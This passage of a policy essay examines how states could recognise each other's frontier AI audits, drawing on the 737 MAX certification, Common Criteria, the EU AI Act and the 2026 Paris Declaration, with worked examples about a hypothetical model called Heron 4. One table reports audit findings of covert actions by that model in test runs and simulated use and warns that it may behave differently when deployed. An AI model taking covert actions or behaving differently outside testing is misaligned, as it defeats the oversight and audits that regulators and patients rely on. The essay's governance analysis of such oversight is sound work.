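The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification and reported in October 2019. It found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act for it, and did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

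This also weakened EASA's review, because a regulator that examines only the unusual parts of a design has to know which parts are unusual. If the manufacturer understates a change and the first regulator misses it, the second may never examine that change.

Before letting the Boeing 737 MAX fly again, EASA carried out its own review of the flight controls, going well beyond MCAS, and made its own test flights in September 2020. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020. EASA lifted its own ten weeks later, with some different conditions, such as letting pilots disconnect a false stall warning. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

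The regulators continued to rely on one another afterwards, and stopping would have been difficult because few countries have enough specialists to certify an airliner from scratch. The same will probably be true of auditing frontier models.

The Swiss regulator might plan a *gap review*, checking only what a foreign audit did not cover. For Heron 4, that would mean testing the medical advice and accepting Lakeshore's other findings. The 737 MAX shows the danger of rechecking none of the covered points. Suppose 3 of an audit's 60 findings are wrong. If the regulator rechecks 6 findings at random, it has about a 28% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. With 20 rechecks, the chance is 71%. Finding rare errors in a single audit through random checks therefore takes many rechecks, though random checks work better across many audits by the same firm. The regulator should choose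 most of its rechecks by how much harm an error could do.

### Findings, verdicts and rules

The precedents recognise different amounts of a foreign body's work. Lakeshore's certificate for Heron 4 shows how much depends on this choice.

One *finding* is that Tamarack released 2 of 14 updates without a security review. Switzerland can accept this as fact even if Swiss law does not require such reviews. The *verdict* is a B, which means Tamarack met the Illinois standard with exceptions. A Swiss official who accepts the verdict also accepts Lakeshore's opinion that the exceptions were not serious enough for a C. To recognise the *rule*, Switzerland would have to declare the Illinois standard equivalent to its own.

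Findings remain true when the law changes. If Illinois tightened its Act next year, Tamarack would still have skipped two reviews, but the B might no longer mean much. The EU–US annex recognises findings, so a new American rule does not by itself prevent the FDA from using Irish reports. The Swiss device certificates, by contrast, were verdicts under matching rules, and they lost recognition when one side changed its rules.

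Recognising a finding leaves the receiving state more work than accepting a verdict, because the state has to apply its own law to the facts. A small country might therefore prefer to accept verdicts. Findings can also omit facts the receiving state needs, because an auditor looks for facts that matter under the auditor's own rules. Lakeshore had no reason to count how often Heron 4 misdiagnosed pneumonia, so recognising all of its findings would not supply that number.

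For AI audits, states should first recognise each other's findings, then each other's verdicts once they share a standard. They should recognise each other's rules last, if at all, because rules on frontier AI are so new that hardly anybody knows yet what compliance with them achieves.

### Assessment bodies outside the EU

The EU's AI Act already has a provision for foreign assessors. Article 39 allows an assessment body from a country outside the EU to do the work of a notified body, on two conditions:

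- The EU has concluded an agreement with the body's country.
- The body meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies, such as independence and competence, or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

Article 39 of the AI Act lets the EU recognise foreign assessors, who would assess products against the EU's rules. It does not make foreign rules equivalent. A laboratory in Zurich could examine an AI diagnostic tool against the Act, but the EU would not accept a certificate issued under Swiss law. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. The EU's agreement with Switzerland would be an obvious place to start, though the two sides would have to extend it to the AI Act.

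Article 39 concerns the work of notified bodies, so it does not cover general-purpose models. The Act deals with those models in a separate chapter, which gives notified bodies no role and leaves supervision to the Commission. Even for high-risk systems, Article 39 has limited scope, because providers in most of the high-risk areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, assess their own systems.

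A foreign auditor of frontier models could take part in EU oversight in two other ways. A developer could choose it as an external evaluator under the code of practice, or the Commission could appoint it as an independent expert to evaluate a model on its behalf. The EU would not have to accept the auditor's findings in either case. If the EU wanted to rely on foreign audits of general-purpose models, it would need a new agreement. The agreement could have the AI Office and foreign institutes exchange factual findings, as the FDA and the European inspectorates do, which would leave the AI Act's own requirements in place.

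### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes instead that an international AI organisation set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, check whether each state meets them, and certify the state's regulation. National regulators would oversee individual companies.

The proposal resembles arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how states oversee their airlines rather than inspecting the airlines directly.

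Trager and colleagues propose backing certification with trade measures. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to those jurisdictions. A state that wanted its companies to sell abroad would then have a strong reason to regulate them properly.

The main advantage is that companies' secrets stay with their national regulators. A government might refuse to let foreign inspectors examine a model's weights but agree to show them how its own regulator works. The arrangement also needs fewer assessments. If 20 states each assessed all the others, they would carry out 20 × 19 = 380 assessments, while a joint body would carry out 20. Common Criteria members already reduce their assessments this way.

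Trade bans would hurt trading partners as well as the uncertified state, so governments might press the organisation to certify an important partner whose regulation was weak. A state can also have a strict law but enforce it poorly, so the assessors would need to see real cases, much as the FDA asked each inspectorate for four inspection reports.

The United States poses a more immediate problem because its states differ on whether to require audits. An assessor would have to decide whether to certify the country as a whole or treat Illinois as a separate jurisdiction.

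Even a careful certification of states could not have ruled out a failure like the 737 MAX's. In 2017 the FAA was perhaps the most respected aviation regulator in the world, and would very probably have passed. Certification is useful evidence that a regulator is generally competent, but a competent regulator can still miss a fault in a particular product. A certified state's partners would therefore need the right to suspend an AI model, just as EASA had the right to ground the aircraft.

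### Whether the standards are too unsettled

A sceptic could accept these precedents and still object that AI auditing is not ready for mutual recognition. Factory inspectors knew what a clean room should look like before the EU and the United States compared their inspection methods. AI assessors still lack agreed standards, which is partly why the UK government held back from accrediting AI assurance firms. A government would also find a poor method harder to drop once it had accepted it by treaty.

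The usual reply is that recognition can begin with narrow test results. States can agree that a model completed 60 of 200 set tasks without agreeing on what makes a model safe. For that they need a common test, a way to identify the model and some evidence that different institutes get similar results.

States can measure whether two institutes run the same test in practice by comparing their results on the same model. Suppose that Swiss and British institutes each draw 200 tasks at random from the same large pool, and that the model's true success rate is 30%. The standard error of the difference between their results is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 4.6 percentage points, so chance alone would produce a difference of no more than about 9 points in 95% of comparisons. If one institute found 25% and the other 45%, they were probably not running the same test, and should find out why before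 either relied on the other's results.

Government AI institutes have begun this kind of work. Their international network has run joint testing exercises since 2024, and the 2025 exercise on AI agents focused on problems of method rather than the models' scores. The institutes can evidently cooperate, but at that point they were still working out how to test.

The reply is convincing for some parts of an audit and weak for others. For Heron 4, the Swiss regulator might divide Lakeshore's results like this:

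| Result in the certificate | Could Switzerland recognise it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 14 updates released without a security review | Yes | Company records can confirm it |
| Covert actions in 2% of test runs | Yes, as the result of that test | Another institute with the same access could repeat it |
| Covert actions in 3% of simulated ordinary use | With caution | The result depends on how realistic the simulation was |
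| Covert actions below the 10% limit in real use | No | This is a prediction, and the model may behave differently in a Swiss hospital |
| Result B under the Illinois rules | No | Switzerland has not accepted the rules or agreed where B ends and C begins |

The results that Switzerland most needs are not the easiest for it to recognise. A hospital regulator would like to know that the model will behave well on its wards, and the sceptic is right about that. But the finding about the updates is already useful, and rejecting it would not make patients safer. An agreement limited to such findings would save the regulator some work, as long as the regulator did not treat them as proof that the model was safe.

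A narrow agreement may or may not lead to a broader one. The EU–US annex grew from human medicines to veterinary ones, and then to some inspections in other countries. Common Criteria members lowered their general limit for recognition to EAL2 twelve years ago and have not raised it since. The FDA watched European auditors at work and read their reports before it relied on them. Common Criteria members also assessed each other, but found that evaluations above EAL2 were not comparable enough without shared test specifications. AI institutes would need both mutual assessment and shared tests. The tests will probably take longer, because each new generation of models can make existing tests too easy.

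## Combining the two parts and choosing members

An agreement on AI audits has two jobs to do for the Swiss regulator. It has to confirm that Lakeshore signed the Heron 4 certificate, and it has to give the regulator grounds to rely on some of what Lakeshore found. A government may be happy to check another country's signatures and still not trust its auditors. An agreement that demanded both would attract few members, so the scheme should have two parts:

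- *Authentication* is open to every member. Each treats the others' registered certificates as genuine unless it sees signs of forgery, and may give them any weight, including none.
- *Acceptance of substance* applies only between members that have assessed each other and listed the findings they will accept.

If authentication is kept separate from acceptance of substance, two rival governments could verify each other's certificates without accepting any of the findings. As with apostilles, a new member's certificates would be accepted as authentic from the start unless somebody objects, but a foreign finding would have no effect until the receiving state has agreed to rely on findings of that kind.

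### The procedure from designation to dispute

The steps below use Heron 4 as the example and assume that the United States and Switzerland have both joined. The time limits are suggestions.

1. *Designation.* Each member names a registration authority, which keeps the register of certificates and of audit firms' public keys. A member that wants others to accept its audits also names a supervisor, a public body that licenses audit firms and repeats some of their work.
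2. *Assessment.* Two members that want to rely on each other's findings examine each other's supervisors, reading audit files and watching audits, much as the FDA did with European inspectorates. They then publish the kinds of finding they will accept, the tests behind them and a date for reassessment.
3. *Audit.* Lakeshore opens a register entry before it starts work and asks Tamarack where it plans to present the certificate. If Tamarack names Switzerland, Lakeshore can get the Swiss regulator's questions and test Heron 4's medical advice while it still has access to the model.
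4. *Certificate.* The lead auditor completes the twelve items and signs.
5. *Registration.* The authority checks the firm's key and licence and makes sure that no item is blank. It does not check the findings. The register should state this beside every entry, or developers will advertise registration as approval.
6. *Presentation.* Tamarack sends the certificate and report to Bern. The regulator checks the hash, the signature and the register, and may not ask for a notary or an apostille as well. In a country outside the scheme, Tamarack might still need both.
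7. *Gap review.* The regulator accepts the findings on its published list and investigates only what the audit did not cover, plus a small random sample of what it did. It has 60 days, and it publishes the result so that other members can use it.
8. *Dispute.* If the regulator doubts a finding, it asks Lakeshore and then Lakeshore's supervisor, which has 30 days to answer. If they still disagree, three technical experts from other members decide whether the evidence supports the finding. They cannot order Switzerland to admit the model.

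Adding Swiss questions at step 3 is probably the cheapest improvement to the procedure, because Lakeshore already has the contracts, access and team it needs. A gap review would need new ones.

The register entry should remain open to updates after the gap review. The World Internet Conference recommends that verification records include the measures a company took against each risk, the remaining risk and the date of the next review. It also recommends retesting the system after a fix. If Tamarack repaired a faulty filter in response to the Swiss review, a regulator in Seoul could see the repair and the retest in the entry.

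Members also have to agree which models the scheme covers. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a report by Howell and Ifayemi for the non-profit Partnership on AI, recommends that governments settle the thresholds for coverage early, because other requirements depend on them. The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of the Illinois one, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties, but Illinois law would not require an audit of it for the EU to use.

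### Five states and one audit

Suppose Tamarack wants to offer Heron 4 in five states, A to E. A full audit takes 30 person-weeks and a gap review takes 6. Tamarack is based in A, where the first audit takes place, and the other four states have assessed A's supervisor. A's audit covers everything B and C require, so they accept it outright. D and E each have extra requirements, so each carries out a gap review.

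| Arrangement | A | B | C | D | E | Total person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate audits | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Authentication alone | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Both parts of the scheme | 30 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 42 |

Authentication alone saves no auditing work, because a state that knows a certificate is genuine but does not rely on it must still run every test. With both parts, the total falls by 108 person-weeks, or 72%. The same number of auditors could then cover about three and a half times as many models, which matters more than the money saved while so few people have the skills to audit them.

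The least certain figure is the six weeks for a gap review. If D and E have very different laws from A, or get poor access to the model, their reviews could take much longer:

| Length of one gap review (person-weeks) | B and C accept outright, D and E review | All four review | Saved by the two outright acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 54 | 12 |
| 15 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 30 | 90 | 150 | 60 |

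When a gap review takes six weeks, most of the saving comes from gap reviews. Even if no state accepted the audit outright, the total would be 54 weeks, 96 fewer than with separate audits. States that hesitate to accept a foreign audit outright can therefore keep a short review of their own and lose little of the saving. When a gap review takes as long as a full audit, outright acceptance saves far more, but it also deserves more suspicion, because B and C would be accepting without any review an audit that D and E found badly incomplete.

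The totals leave out the work of assessing A's supervisor. If each of the four partners spent 50 person-weeks on this, the assessments would take 200 person-weeks in total. Since each audit would save 108 person-weeks, the scheme would make up for this by the second audit.

Relying on a single audit also makes it more likely that a serious fault will go unnoticed, a drawback that is less visible. If each audit has a 20% chance of missing a certain fault, five independent audits would all miss it with a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five states rely on one audit, the probability is close to 20%, unless a gap review happens to find the fault. Real audits are less independent than this because firms use similar tests, but some of the work that the scheme removes would have caught mistakes. Members should use part of the time saved for extra checks. A second team could spend ten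 weeks repeating the tests for the most dangerous abilities, bringing the total to 52 weeks.

### A treaty or a non-binding arrangement

The Apostille Convention had to be a treaty because it needed to override many countries' laws requiring legalisation. An authentication scheme for AI audits has less to override, because a regulator can check a digital signature without anyone's permission, and a court that insists on formal proof can ask for an apostille.

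The main legal obstacle to accepting the substance of a foreign audit is domestic law. If Swiss law requires the health regulator to make its own assessment, the regulator cannot rely on Lakeshore's findings until parliament changes the law, even if Switzerland has signed an agreement to accept them. Once the law allows it, the regulator could rely on foreign findings under either kind of agreement.

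A treaty would bind later governments, so developers could be more confident that a certificate would still be recognized in three years. It would also take years to negotiate and to amend, and a test written into the treaty could be obsolete before the treaty took effect. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

The Common Criteria arrangement on IT security shows that a legally non-binding agreement can last. Its members have recognised each other's certificates since 2000, and they rewrote its central rule in two years. The arrangement's weakness is that a developer has no remedy if a regulator ignores a certificate.

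A non-binding arrangement might also let in governments below the national level. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and some of their agreements with foreign governments need the consent of Congress. But California linked its carbon market to Quebec's, and in 2020 a federal court rejected the federal government's challenge to the link. An Illinois agency might therefore be able to join an arrangement that the federal government stayed out of. It could expect opposition, since an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

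Regulators should probably begin with a non-binding arrangement and keep the tests in annexes that they can revise every few months. If the arrangement works, they can later turn its stable parts, such as the duty to recognise registered signatures, into a treaty.

### Objections, suspension and national security

A party to the Apostille Convention has only six months to object to a new member. Members of an AI scheme should be able to object to another member's registration authority at any time, because a register that was secure in 2028 may not be in 2032. They should have to give a reason related to the register, for example that it lists nonexistent audit firms.

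Acceptance of substance needs no right to object, since it takes effect only between two members that agree to it. The danger is that established members will protect their own AI companies by refusing to assess a newcomer. A newcomer whose requests went unanswered for a year could be entitled to an assessment by a joint team, with a published report. No member would have to act on the report, but a favorable report would make a refusal harder to defend.

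Members also need to be able to stop relying on each other quickly, and to stop no more than the problem requires:

| Problem | What a member may suspend | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate looks unsound | Reliance on that certificate | The supervisor's review of the audit |
| A firm has concealed faults | Reliance on all the firm's certificates | The supervisor's investigation of the firm |
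| A supervisor ignores bad audits | Acceptance of all findings from that member | A new assessment |
| Somebody has broken into a register | Authentication of entries made since the break-in | A joint technical inspection |

A suspension should take effect at once, as EASA's grounding of the 737 MAX did, because people could die while a member waits for consent. The suspending member should publish its reasons within a week, and the suspension should end after six months unless that member produces evidence for renewing it. Disputes over tariffs or market access should not be grounds for suspension. Swiss makers of medical devices lost recognition during a wider political dispute, and the same could happen to AI audit certificates under a scheme without this rule.

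National security is the hardest exception to limit. The main treaty on trade in goods lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2019 that panels could still check whether the circumstances named in the treaty existed. Governments would probably not let an AI body check even that much, since the evidence might be a classified report on how a model helps build weapons.

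The scheme could instead let any member invoke national security without proof but attach a consequence to doing so. If the United States withheld the part of an audit that dealt with biological weapons, the certificate would record the omission, and other members would treat the subject as unaudited. They could then test it themselves or refuse the model. A member could also exclude whole uses, such as military systems and power grids, from the findings it accepts. It should announce these exclusions when it joins, so that developers know about them before paying for an audit.

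### Shopping for a lenient auditor

If B accepts audits from A, C and D equally, a developer can take its model to whichever of those countries has the least demanding auditors. Audit firms that want the business then have a reason to become less demanding, and so does a government that wants to attract an audit industry.

A developer can gain from shopping among auditors even if every auditor is honest. Suppose its safeguards are borderline, and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of giving them a clean result. If the developer tries three auditors and presents only the best result, its chance of having a clean one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With five auditors, it is 83%.

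Opening a register entry before each audit begins would expose audits that a developer abandons, but only if regulators can search all members' registers together. Otherwise, a Swiss regulator could see a clean audit from Singapore and miss two that the developer abandoned in Illinois.

Standards can also fall. Howell and Ifayemi warn that efforts to align countries' documentation rules must not end in agreement on a "lowest common denominator". This could happen with audits if members adopted only the tests that the weakest supervisor could manage. Acceptance between pairs of states reduces the pressure to lower standards, because stricter members can agree on more tests among themselves.

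Counting clean results is not enough to detect a lenient audit firm, because a lenient firm attracts developers with weak safeguards, while a strict one may be left with the careful developers. Both might give clean results to 70% of their clients.

The random samples in gap reviews provide better evidence because they compare a firm's findings with someone else's on the same points. Suppose members recheck 10 random findings from each of 12 certificates issued by A's firms, 120 in all. If sound auditing has a 3% error rate, members should expect between three and four errors from sound firms. If A's firms are lenient and get 10% wrong, members should expect 12. If members investigate whenever they find eight or more errors, they would catch lenient firms about 92% of the time and wrongly investigate sound ones about 3% of the time.

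These figures assume errors are independent. But one careless team might make several in the same audit, so eight errors spread over eight certificates would be stronger evidence than eight in one. Members should also leave out rechecks they chose because the finding looked doubtful, since those would make any firm appear worse than it is.

Shipping has used a similar method for decades. A ship's owner can largely choose which country's flag it sails under, and many flag states leave safety inspections to private societies, so port authorities around Europe and the North Atlantic inspect visiting ships themselves. They publish lists that rank flag states and private societies by how often inspectors detain their ships, and they inspect ships with a poorly ranked flag more often. AI regulators could shorten their gap reviews for members with a good record and lengthen them for those with a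 bad one. However, ports inspect thousands of ships a year and there may be only a few dozen frontier audits, so a reliable ranking would take much longer to build.

Members could get some evidence sooner by giving every firm the same test model with a planted fault. A firm that missed a fault most others found would need to explain why. Firms would probably guess they were being tested and take more care than usual, so finding the fault would be weaker evidence about the quality of their normal work than missing it.

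It is better to let developers choose their auditor and country, and to make the choice visible, than to accept only audits from the state where the developer has its headquarters. The headquarters rule would be simpler, but that state may have the strongest wish to see the company succeed, and the rule would give its supervisor a captive market. A developer that changes auditors or countries just after a bad result should expect a longer gap review, although it may have an innocent reason, such as a rule requiring it to rotate audit firms.

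### The Paris Declaration

The closest thing to a political foundation for such a scheme dates from 9 November 2026, when President Macron of France hosted a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. They agreed on what the French call the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which contains several commitments that bear on audits:

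- Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards.
- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and create a shared public repository.
- They will ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".
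- Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

A standardised format for findings would supply much of what an audit certificate needs. But the declaration does not define a qualified evaluator, mention mutual recognition, set a deadline or provide any means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak.

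The published versions differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, which includes audits.

The list of signatories has also changed. Canada's version lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies on both lists, and the declaration remains open to other signatories.

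The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six developers in the White House accord, only OpenAI and Anthropic are on the Paris lists. Neither Switzerland nor the EU as an institution is on them, though three EU member states are.

### What the United States, the EU and China have agreed

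The United States has rejected international regulation of AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). A White House official had already announced that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The White House accord is with companies rather than other states.

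The US government does sign narrower agreements. In November it joined Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Any audit scheme would have to respect this concern, because an auditor's files can contain the information that these ten states want to protect.

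The EU has gone furthest in law. In August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has also backed a proposal, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 more countries, for an international monitor of AI safety. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, which gives the office a practical reason to use other countries' findings. But the EU has not agreed to accept any foreign audit of a general-purpose model.

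China has put its effort into a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, its stated purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. These are broad enough to include work on audits, but agreeing to found an organisation does not commit countries to recognising audits. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first dialogue on AI between the two countries in September, though a dialogue commits neither side to anything.

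These governments disagree more about regulation than about testing. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, observes that the EU, China and the United States have chosen different policies, while experts and governments increasingly agree that today's evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in real use. Agreeing on this problem does not give them a shared testing method, but it gives their technical bodies something to work on together.

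### The network of government institutes

The most practical cooperation so far is among the government institutes that test AI models. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members included the United States and the EU, but not China. In February 2026, little more than a year after its first joint test, the network published its members' points of agreement on automated evaluations. The US standards institute announced the publication, so American officials were still taking part in such technical work while their government opposed new oversight bodies.

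The Paris Declaration recognises that the network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable. Regulators need comparable results before they can accept the substance of a certificate, but comparability does not guarantee acceptance. The network cannot bind regulators, and its institutes mostly test models rather than audit companies.

The World Internet Conference's report, which had Chinese and British co-leads, similarly recommends that governments begin with exchanges about methods and joint evaluations, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The report does not represent any government's position, and its survey suggests that it is still early for mutual recognition. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined have stable arrangements for notifying each other of AI risks across borders and holding joint exercises, which require much less trust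 than accepting an audit.

A small pilot would be a sensible start. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, propose that a handful of countries test whether their regulatory systems can work together and share the results openly. Financial regulators already do this with new products through the Global Financial Innovation Network.

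Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are the obvious candidates, because all four signed the Paris Declaration and were founding members of the institutes' network. They could audit one model from OpenAI or Anthropic, issue a certificate and time the gap reviews to replace the invented six weeks with a real figure. France could take part in the tests, but it could not accept the audit in place of the AI Act's requirements, because the Commission supervises general-purpose models. The other three would have to decide what the certificate was for, since none of them has a law that requires a frontier AI audit.
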